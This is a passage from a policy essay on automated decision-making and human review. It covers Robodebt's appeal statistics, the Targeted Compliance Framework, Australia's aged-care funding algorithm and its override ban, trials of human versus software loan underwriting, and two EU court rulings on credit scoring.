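An agency can have authority to automate without using it, so these figures do not show that 19 agencies are hiding something. The OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed automation at only two. One agency stated on its website that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. Robodebt's averaging was not AI either, so the student would not have learned about it from a similar statement.

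Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, was among the four that disclosed. It has a web page about automation and tells people when a service they are applying for may use it. The student still would not learn from this that software produced her debt, or that it did so by averaging. According to Carney, interested people knew by early 2018 that Robodebt involved a computer, but the details of the method stayed secret.

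### Understanding the debt and disputing it

The letters that the Department of Human Services (DHS) sent before 20 January 2017 did not include a phone number or explain how to ask for a reassessment, according to Ombudsman findings reported by Crikey (2017). Kathryn Campbell, then the head of DHS, told senators that it had written to everyone with a debt about their review rights, but those letters may not have explained how to request a review.

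The need to find evidence kept other people from getting a review. Community Legal Centres Australia notes evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements, although the department could have demanded the documents itself. A student whose old employer had closed might therefore have been unable to start a review. Some people could not respond because of disability or distress, and former recipients had no reason to check their government inbox.

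In 2017 DHS promised registered mail, simpler language and 28 days to respond instead of 21, according to SBS's *Senate committee investigates Centrelink debt recovery*. These changes still left most people outside the process. The New Daily's *Centrelink plans 1.6 million robo-debt reviews* (2019) reported the department's admission that 60% of the people it targeted either would not talk to Centrelink or dropped out part way through. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% had not made contact. The later figure also includes people who began and gave up, so the two are not quite comparable.

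These percentages show how people responded to the income check. Some who ignored it objected later, as Deanna Amato did after losing her tax refund. Others replied only to agree with the employer's annual figure. The share who disputed a debt was therefore probably well below half.

### Waiting for an answer

A person who objected had to go through two internal reviews before applying to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. First the original decision-maker reconsidered the debt, a step DHS had added to the one required by law. Then an authorised review officer carried out the legally required review. DHS's target for completing a review is 49 days, which Carney calls generous, and some reviews take much longer.

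Some people who disputed a Robodebt could not take it to a tribunal. A tribunal can generally review only a final decision, and Carney reports that DHS deliberately avoided making one in Robodebt cases, or delayed it when people pressed for one. Those people had to keep arguing with the department or give up.

In 2022 an explanation from a subject-matter expert replaced the reconsideration step. Carney worries that people will still think this step is compulsory. Compulsory internal reviews also reduce the number of appeals in Britain.

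People could lose money they did not owe while they waited for a review. In 2017 Centrelink said it would pause recovery during a review. This removed one reason not to ask for one, but it did not help people who had never opened Centrelink's letter.

### Who reached the tribunal, and who won

Carney estimated that one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. This took a great deal of work because DHS had not labelled the cases, so somebody had to inspect files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible, so nobody knows how many people asked for one, or how many lost one and gave up.

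The tribunal figure therefore understates how many people objected. SBS reported that thousands had their debts reduced, some to zero, after they provided more evidence. Those corrections count in favour of review on request, although people got them only by doing the department's investigation themselves.

People who reached the tribunal usually won. The Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because DHS had used averaging, and 114 in which it accepted averaging, a success rate of 79%, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Together, that is about one case for every 1,450 debts, somewhat more than Carney estimated. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, put the number of adverse rulings at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The counts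 probably differ because people classified the cases differently, but on any of them, fewer than one debt in 1,000 reached the tribunal.

Carney was one of the tribunal members who made these rulings. On 8 March 2017 he decided that averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. His appointment ended that September. The Commission found too little evidence to infer that ending it was an attempt to prevent scrutiny.

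### How DHS could lose and carry on

Carney's March ruling required DHS to recalculate the person's debt from fortnightly salary records, which DHS had the legal power to obtain. A DHS lawyer found no legal error in the ruling and no grounds for appeal, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Royal Commission. DHS accepted the loss but kept averaging other people's incomes. It believed it was entitled to do so because not every tribunal member had adopted Carney's reasoning.

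Losing in this way cost DHS little. If each of the 431 adverse rulings had cancelled an average debt of A$2,200, the department would have given up less than A$1 million of the A$1.75 billion in debts that the scheme raised. As long as so few people asked for review, it could concede every case and keep almost all of the money.

An appeal would have been much riskier for the government because second-level hearings were public, while first-level hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the resulting decisions. In 2018 a departmental lawyer noted that appealing against one ruling would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the scheme's "whole approach". The Department of Social Services (DSS) discontinued that appeal. Carney counts about 210 rulings that the scheme was unlawful, and the government did not take any of them to a public hearing.

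Secrecy also made it harder for later applicants to win, because DHS did not tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings or its decision not to appeal them. According to the Commission, the 114 decisions that accepted averaging had not considered the relevant law. Some of the people in those cases might have won if the tribunal member had seen Carney's reasoning. The student, deciding whether to spend months on a dispute, could not have known that about four out of five people were winning.

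Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the appeals branch at DHS, told the Commission that she had not read the March ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported her saying that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is fewer than three decisions a month per person. In any case, her branch had already produced a summary of the relevant rulings, and by 18 May 2017 the department's chief lawyer had a version that included Carney's.

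Carney's reasoning had more effect once he published it in a journal article in April 2018, after leaving the tribunal. That article and another tribunal ruling led DSS to seek legal advice from Clayton Utz, but it left the advice in draft. Averaging continued for another 15 months.

The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can publish anonymised first-level decisions. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions, from both levels, by the end of July. Publishing so few matters little if they are the important ones, but second-level social security hearings are no longer public, so outsiders depend on the tribunal to select the important decisions.

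### What a success rate leaves out

People who ask for a review are not a random sample, so a 79% success rate does not mean that about 79% of all the debts were wrong. Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 decisions. At each agency, 1,000 people ask for a review, the reviewers make no mistakes, and 800 people win.

| | Wrong decisions | Share of wronged people who ask | Error rate among people who do not ask |
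|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency A** | 2,000 | 40% | 1.2% |
| **Agency B** | 40,000 | 2% | 39.6% |

Both agencies can report the same number of reviews and the same 80% success rate even though Agency B has made 20 times as many mistakes, so appeal statistics alone are not enough to distinguish them.

One would usually expect the success rate of challenges to overstate how often decisions are wrong, because people are more likely to object when they know a decision is wrong and can prove it. Under Robodebt, the rate understated the errors. Averaged income alone could not lawfully support a debt, so the undisputed debts that rested on it were unfounded too. The tribunal's results do not show how many of the people who left their debts undisputed had actually been overpaid.

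Finding the error rate among people who do not ask for review requires rechecking their cases. Agencies seldom do this on a large scale, and Carney describes his estimate for Robodebt as a world first. Michigan provides a partial comparison. The state later reviewed fraud findings that had not been through an appeal and reversed most of those its computer had made alone. Only 4,955 cases had already been through an appeal. Even if the computer alone had decided all of them, they would be at most about one in eight of the computer-only findings. Most of the people the computer wrongly accused had therefore not had the error corrected on appeal.

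### What could bring in the people who stay silent

Supporters of review on request can fairly object that Robodebt met almost none of the conditions they would set. More wronged people would probably ask for review if letters were clear and objecting was easy. How many more is uncertain, because the changes DHS made in 2017 did not make its notices clear enough to test this. Community Legal Centres Australia reported in 2023 that debt letters still gave little information about how or why a debt had arisen.

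Legal aid can help people who understand that something is wrong but cannot argue their case. Carney cites research by Amy Widman, who identifies a lack of legal aid as a key barrier to administrative justice in the United States. In Robodebt, however, legal aid helped most by taking a case to court. With help from Victoria Legal Aid, Amato obtained an admission that protected people who had never complained. Hundreds of tribunal rulings had failed to protect them. Carney warns that Australian law does not guarantee funding for such cases or stop a future government from directing legal aid bodies not to bring them.

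Automatic review reaches more people because nobody has to ask. When the government refunded debts based on averaged income in 2020, about 381,000 people got money back, compared with the few hundred who had won at the tribunal. But the agency first had to work out whose debts it had calculated this way. After averaging ended, officials told a Senate committee that they had no data set of these people and would have to check each of 734,000 debts, according to The Canberra Times' *Hundreds of staff on robodebt clean up but few answers*. If the agency had recorded how it calculated each debt, it could have found everyone affected as soon as one person won.

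A single challenge can protect other people, as it did in the Australian case about earnings that fell across two payment fortnights. After a tribunal panel ruled on that case in 2024, officials fairly quickly suspended recovery of other overpayments affected by the same problem. In Britain, however, after similar rulings about Universal Credit claimants with irregular earnings, the government refused to make general changes to the benefit, the country's main one for working-age people, because it considered rebuilding the system too expensive.

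## What happened when Australia limited human discretion again

Since Robodebt ended, two Australian programmes have again limited what officials can do about a computer's result. In one, software cancelled unemployment payments even though Parliament had let officials choose whether to cancel them. In the other, an algorithm sets older people's home-care funding, and the assessors who interview them are not allowed to change it. Both programmes involve staff, so they show how much people can achieve without the power to decide the outcome.

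### The Targeted Compliance Framework

To keep an unemployment payment, many Australians must apply for a set number of jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a largely automated system of warnings and penalties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the policy, and Services Australia pays and cancels the benefits.

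The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how penalties build up in stages. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits Services Australia interviews them, and if it considers them capable of doing the tasks, they enter a "penalty zone". The next failure costs them a week's payment, and the one after that costs two weeks'. After a third, their payment is cancelled, and they get no money for four weeks and have to reapply. Few people in this position have savings to live on. Even the usual top rate of the main payment, A$836.50 a fortnight, was below one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult, A$978.

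Before a cancellation, an official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment. This matched the law until April 2022, when Parliament changed the rule that a payment "must" be cancelled to say that it "may" be. Officials then also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response when someone had no reasonable excuse. The government's explanation of the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

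However, the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded the failure. Officials never considered the new question and could not have acted on the answer. A human was in the loop but decided only part of what the law required.

Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments unlawfully in this way. Another 45 lost payments under a related provision after DEWR decided to pause cancellations. The Ombudsman's finding concerns legality, so it does not show how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. But doing so would have taken little staff time. At an hour per case, it would have taken one official a little over half a year of work, spread over more than two years.

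### How both agencies missed the change

DEWR saw the amendment as a way to bring the law into line with existing practice, so it did not change its procedures or software. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting on the draft was "critically important". DEWR assured it that existing processes would stay the same, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

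Routine checks missed the error too. DEWR tested whether its software followed the department's business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that it had compared the software with the law. Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but it assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

External lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. It made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman until late November. The Ombudsman thought that DEWR knew enough to stop in March and that it had made job seekers carry the risk by continuing.

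The 2022 law also included a safeguard that might have exposed the error. It required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility. A draft would have required reasonable steps to check the quality of automated processes. After the Robodebt Royal Commission reported in July 2023, DEWR postponed the framework to make it consistent with a planned government-wide law on automated decisions. By August 2025 DEWR still had not issued it. A reform prompted by Robodebt had therefore delayed a protection that Parliament had already required, and the planned law has not been passed either.

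Two other errors in the software had wrongly extended the time 1,165 people spent in the penalty zone. The consultancy Deloitte completed a review of the system in June 2025. Deloitte found the system increasingly unstable and could give no assurance that the system's decisions were appropriate.

In December 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how the agencies were making amends. The Ombudsman found their approach neither fair nor reasonable, according to ACOSS (2025), the welfare council that had warned ministers about income averaging in 2016. DEWR has paused several kinds of penalty. It also accepted all the recommendations that applied to it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

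The government also announced A$44 million to repair the framework, largely for "human decision-makers" who would consider individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The time they could give each case depends on which decisions they review. ACOSS counted a million payment suspensions in one year. If staff had to examine them all, most would get little attention, since the entire A$44 million would pay for about 35 minutes per case at A$75 an hour. Cancellations are much rarer, so staff could spend far longer on each one.

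### How answers become a level of home care

In the job-seeker case, the software removed a choice that Parliament had given officials. Aged care is a harder case because the law itself rules out such a choice.

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for care in older people's own homes. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. If needed, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 clinically validated instruments, such as tests of memory or mobility. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels, directs them to a separate home-support programme, or classifies them as ineligible for both. A second algorithm rates how urgently they need a Support at Home place.

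Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three parts of the funding calculation:

- what the person is able to do;
- how well their needs are already being met;
- "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

Suppose two women both need help to shower. One has a daughter who comes every morning, and the other lives alone, so her unmet need is greater. A condition that complicates her care might raise her level further.

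The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, explain how abilities and unmet needs count towards a level. But they leave out the regression equations (formulas whose weights come from statistical analysis of data) used for compounding factors. Someone with the Rules and a copy of their own answers therefore could not fully check the result. An official wrote in October 2025 that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but they would have needed the equations.

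### How assessors lost the override

In May 2025 the department's guidance explicitly let assessors adjust the tool's result, and the software had buttons to do so, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, later objected to making assessors accept its result. The design had included space for assessors' notes so that their judgement could refine the result, HelloCare (2026) reported.

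The released documents show that the department prepared a new assessment manual for release on 31 October, the day before Support at Home began. The manual limited overrides to recommendations for residential care and for short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care. A message to assessment staff told them not to use the override function to "alter an individual's ongoing home support classification", for example by moving someone from level 3 to level 4. Officials also had talking points for telephone calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Assessors who planned to recommend ongoing home support had to accept the tool's result.

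The button stayed in the software, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. But the department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

Officials prepared answers to the objections they expected. One question, which began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", was how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. In their answer, officials cited the data behind the algorithm and promised regular monitoring. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. They could not, but they could use culturally appropriate tests during the interview.

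The department told assessment organisations that it was following legal guidance. The Rules set the criteria for each funding level, and the department concluded that nobody could recommend or approve a different level for ongoing care. If that is correct, the government would have to change the law to restore the override, because an email to staff could not do so.

### What Taylor Fry had advised

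In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial, then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data suited a system that would "operate alongside funding assessments" in 2024-25 without determining anyone's funding. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding before using it fully. Its opinion took into account that a person might still make the final decision. It did not examine whether the algorithm worked well enough to replace that person.

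The evidence from the 22,000 trial assessments was also uneven. Assessors used the instruments for incontinence and depression in less than 3% of assessments each, or fewer than about 660. Taylor Fry reasonably thought this was probably because few participants met the criteria for using them, but it still left less data about how those conditions combine with others.

The department collected more data before Support at Home began. More than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). That year may have provided part of the trial period Taylor Fry wanted. But the Ombudsman objected that the department's trials and consultations had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. They do not appear to have tested the final arrangement, in which the algorithm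 sets real funding that no assessor can change.

### The department's case

The department mainly argues that aged-care money is limited and that older people with similar needs should receive the same amount. This argument for consistency is stronger here than for a welfare debt, because how much help someone needs can't be worked out from a payslip. Two experienced assessors may disagree in good faith, and the more generous one would use up money that another person also needs.

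Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, also says the new system is faster. In an interview reported in The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), he said that the median wait for an assessment was under a month, down from as long as ten months, and that the government expected about half a million assessments this year. The ten months must have been an extreme case, because the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days in October 2025, just before Support at Home began, according to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Waits do seem to have shortened, but this is weak evidence for banning overrides, because the assessor has already done the interview by the time the tool produces a level.

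Rae also said there had "always been human oversight", because a person carries out every assessment. The British guidance on automated decisions is stricter and does not count entering the data as human involvement in the outcome. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department's spokesperson similarly said that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" first. That can make assessors answerable for a result they have no power to correct.

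### The assessors' case

Assessors argue that they can recognise needs the algorithm misjudges. Motor neurone disease, the clearest example, can paralyse a person within months, so someone who copes today may soon need constant help. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority route for people with the disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of rapidly worsening cases, according to the Aged Care Guide. The route does not cover people with other fast-moving diseases, who must wait for the government to recognise the same problem in their cases.

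The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a more ordinary dispute. Its author's partner has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old programme, but the algorithm assigned level 3 of eight, which provides much less support. An outsider cannot tell from this account which level was right. An assessor who had seen the partner walk could have judged better, but could not have acted on that judgement.

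Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the 11 instruments are another source of error. Mistakes can compound when the algorithm combines their results. In an invented example, if an assessor uses five instruments and each independently has a 90% chance of measuring the person correctly, all five will be correct only 59% of the time. Researchers have also not established whether the tool's assessments predict how people fare afterwards.

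The algorithm also does not guarantee the consistency that the department wants. It gives the same level to people with the same recorded answers, but assessors may record the same person differently. About one in four people are assessed by phone and never meet their assessor, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*. If a proud man says he can manage the stairs, an assessor who visits can watch him try, but one on the phone may take his word for it.

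The ban could even make the data worse. An assessor who thinks a level is too low might change the answers until the tool produces a higher one. Overrides with written reasons would have shown the department where its assessors thought the algorithm was wrong. Altered answers hide this and could mislead whoever next adjusts the formula.

### How many people asked for a review

People have 28 days after receiving a decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider their level. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that about 800 had done so by late March 2026. If assessments were already running at half a million a year, about one in 250 led to a request.

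That number does not show outcomes, and as in Robodebt, few requests do not necessarily mean few errors. Someone with a serious illness may reasonably doubt that a review is worth the effort if it leads only to another assessment by the same tool.

### The Ombudsman's findings

Pressure on the government grew during 2026. In February Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked Rae whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the features of the programme that were too often speeding up older people's decline. The government made a concession that month, but critics called it a "damning admission", according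 to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, and its public information did not adequately explain how answers produced a result. The department had also not complied with the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, one on review and transparency and the other on independent monitoring.

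The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. This is compatible with the official's view a year earlier that the model was not a black box, because the people who have a formula can understand it even if nobody else can. On 6 October, 20 days before the Ombudsman's report, the department published information about the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

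The Ombudsman's findings are good evidence that the department could not properly justify or correct its decisions. They do not show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than assessors would, because the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

The Ombudsman nevertheless recommended a law that would let an official replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. One can support this without knowing the error rate, since any tool used half a million times a year will produce some serious errors. But the error rate matters for deciding how often officials should use the power.

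### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The government accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations but did not adopt the broad override. Rae instead cited an escalation route that Parliament had approved in October and that is due to start on 11 January 2027. Under it, an assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a department official agrees, the person can have what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach".

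Rae rightly described escalation and override as "importantly different". Escalation is for people whose kind of case the tool can't assess, while an override corrects a wrong result for a particular person. A woman with common conditions who was given an obviously too low level might therefore qualify only for an override.

| Route | Who can use it | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Someone whose assessment contains an error, if an official requests the change within 42 days | The mistaken entry, and possibly the level |
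| Review | Anyone who asks in writing within 28 days | The person may get another assessment with the tool |
| Escalation, from 11 January 2027 | Someone whose complex conditions the tool cannot properly assess | An official can allow a different clinical method |
| Override, as the Ombudsman proposes | Someone whose result is clinically inappropriate or against their best interests | An official can choose a different level |

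A bill before Parliament would restore human overrides. According to the Aged Care Guide, it would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to a reassessment if they believe the result is wrong. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

In November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to allow overrides. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and higher costs, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. This is a stronger claim about the tool's effects than the Ombudsman made. The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

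The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving in a similar direction. Healthed reports that the scheme plans to assess each participant's support needs and then use computer-guided planning tools to generate a budget. Critics already call this "robo-planning". Whether the comparison with Robodebt is fair will depend largely on whether an official can set a different budget when the generated one does not meet a person's needs.

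### How to test whether an override helps

Assessors may be right that they would improve on the algorithm, but this is worth checking, because reviewers in experiments often reverse correct results as well as wrong ones. Aged-care assessors have an advantage over many of those reviewers, because they have spoken to the person they are assessing and may have seen the home.

The department could begin by asking assessors to record the level they would choose before they see the algorithm's. This would apply Taylor Fry's advice to people, testing their judgement without affecting funding. Experienced clinicians could then review a random sample of cases without knowing whether the assessor or the algorithm had chosen each level. The sample should include cases where the two agreed, since both can be wrong.

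Because a panel's opinion doesn't prove that care is better, the department could also run a randomized trial. It could let assessors overrule the automated result in a randomly chosen half of the cases where they disagree with it, then compare hospital admissions, falls and moves into residential care between the two groups. If 12% of people in disputed cases normally go to hospital within six months, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 10%. At half a million assessments a year, the department would have enough cases in about two months if assessors disagreed with one result in ten.

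Some people in the trial would not get the level their assessor thought they needed, but at present that happens to everyone whose assessor disagrees with the tool.

The trial would also have to account for differences in funding. If assessors mostly raised people's levels, those people might do better because they received more care, while others waited longer for a share of the same budget. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same total funding and let the algorithm distribute one group's share. Researchers should also check whether assessors grant more increases to people with articulate relatives, a pattern that would support the department's concern about equity.

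## Lending: where human judgement helps and where it hurts

Researchers have already tested human discretion in lending with trials like the one that could settle the dispute over aged-care overrides. Lending suits such trials because lenders can count defaults. In these trials, underwriters, the people who decide whether to lend, often did worse than software when they were under pressure to win business. They did better than software mainly when they had information about the borrower that it lacked.

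### From application to decision

Suppose a woman applies online for a car loan of A$10,000. The lender's software combines her answers with a credit bureau's record of her debts and missed payments, compares her with earlier borrowers, and estimates the chance she will default. Lenders usually express this estimate as a score, with higher scores for safer borrowers.

The lender then needs a cut-off. Say it earns A$1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses A$4,000 on a default. If *p* is the chance of default, lending makes money on average only if

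*(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 4,000,*

which is true when *p* is below 20%.

Some lenders let software decide the clear cases and send those near the cut-off to an underwriter, who may phone the applicant or ask for payslips. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States, calls these cases a "gray band" in its *Comment for 1002.9*. Some systems also refuse anyone with a particular mark on their record, such as a bankruptcy, whatever their score. The amount of automation varies even within a single lender, according to *When Models Fail*, a paper on car loans.

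### How a refusal differs from a welfare debt

A reviewer can check a welfare debt against payslips, but cannot check whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If a lender refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 20%, it refuses people with a 25% chance, although three out of four of them would have repaid. Refusing one of those three does not show that the score was wrong. A reviewer can more easily check the facts behind the score, such as whether an applicant missed a payment in March.

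A loan applicant has no right to the loan, whereas the law entitles people to a benefit if they meet its conditions. She can try other lenders, but if they use the same credit bureau, an error in her file will count against her there too.

A lender could estimate how many good borrowers it turns away by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the example, 100 loans to people with a 25% chance of default would lose A$25,000 on average, which a large lender could afford to spend on checking its cut-off.

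### Underwriters against software

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, half to software and half to human underwriters. The applications led to about 140,000 loans.

The software's loans earned an average profit of 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the underwriters' loans. The default rate on the software's loans was 1.6 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 7%. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the lender's gain came from customers paying more.

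Competition caused much of the underwriters' trouble. Car dealers offer a loan to several lenders, and an underwriter wins it by bidding a low interest rate. This lender required an exception and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters who wanted to win could favour risky borrowers just below that threshold, and the borrowers they approved there did have weaker credit records and more debt. After three years, the software's loans just below the threshold had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans there.

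In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen and colleagues found that software and underwriters performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' results got much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. This contradicts the idea that people do best on unusual applications, such as those from borrowers with little credit history.

This is strong evidence against replacing such software with underwriters who decide alone. It is weaker evidence on having a person check the software's result, because the lender did not try that. It also does not show how many good borrowers the software and the underwriters each turned away.

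### Letting people adjust the software's result

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested discretion with 428 suppliers that let their business customers pay later. An online platform gave every supplier a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. A randomly chosen half also got a slider that let them raise or lower the limit to reflect their own knowledge. (Costello sat on the platform's advisory board.)

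Overall, customers' payment records and credit scores improved more for suppliers with the slider. But credit risk fell only among private firms that had neither public accounts nor social media. Discretion made no measurable difference for other private firms or public companies. When suppliers faced strong competition for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more orders. Some may have knowingly accepted that tradeoff.

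Discretion helped with obscure firms but not with complicated car loans, perhaps because the suppliers knew more about their applicants. A supplier may have dealt with a small firm for years. The car lender bought its loans through dealerships, so its underwriters probably knew little about an applicant beyond what was in the file. If so, sending a difficult case to a person makes sense only if that person has some way to learn more about it.

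Evidence from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses supports this. The company had let AI decide on loans alone since 2021, but a cap on interest rates stopped the AI from charging risky borrowers more, and it began rejecting too many applicants. In mid-2023 the company brought back loan officers to make the final decision. They read the AI's report, then usually spend about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

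*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with what the company would have earned by following the program's recommendations. The officers added value in 52% of cases, but on average their decisions reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The program had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved, so with this small average reduction in profit, the company lent to many businesses it would otherwise have turned away. The study covers only approved loans, so it cannot show whether the officers also refused good applicants. Its profit comparison also depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the company had followed the program.

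Officers did better when they used information that is hard to put in a database, such as an applicant's explanation of a lawsuit or details about their suppliers. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding late on a Friday, when they may have had weekly targets to meet. They also did worse when they were tired or the applicant's industry was unfamiliar. In July 2024 the company began explicitly judging officers on defaults as well as volume. This reduced most of the harm from personal ties and targets, but complexity and fatigue worsened decisions more than before, perhaps because officers now had more to think about.

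Explaining an algorithm's recommendation can help people choose when to overrule it. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Lu described the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, especially in cases where the factors seemed inconsistent. With the algorithm's help, they wrongly rejected fewer people without approving significantly more who defaulted. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

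### Unequal treatment

A lender can make money while treating some groups of applicants unfairly. Jansen and colleagues cite earlier research that found less discrimination by algorithmic lenders, but their own experiment did not measure discrimination. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, an experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators showed less gender bias when they had both a lot of information about applicants and the machine's explanations. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, however, professionals who saw similar explanations still absorbed a program's bias.

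Some unfairness cannot be seen in any single file. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived at their address for less than two years. This excludes 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% of everyone else, although short-term residents in both groups repay as reliably as longer-term residents. An underwriter who reads one refusal sees a rule applied correctly. Only someone who compares refusals and repayments across groups would find the problem, so individual review cannot replace testing the rule across groups.

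### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

European law generally restricts decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on who makes the decision when a credit bureau produces a score and a bank acts on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that tells lenders how likely people are to repay.

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

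In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Under the opposite ruling, SCHUFA, the company that produced the score, would not have had to explain it because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

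The ruling still allows credit scores, but a bureau whose scores largely decide loan applications must meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR and provide the safeguards that apply.

How far the ruling applies depends on how lenders use credit scores. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of banks' practice (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If a bank gives real weight to other evidence and often lends to people with low scores, the bureau can argue that its score is only one input.

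### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation is owed

In a second case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could make sense of it. The judges suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

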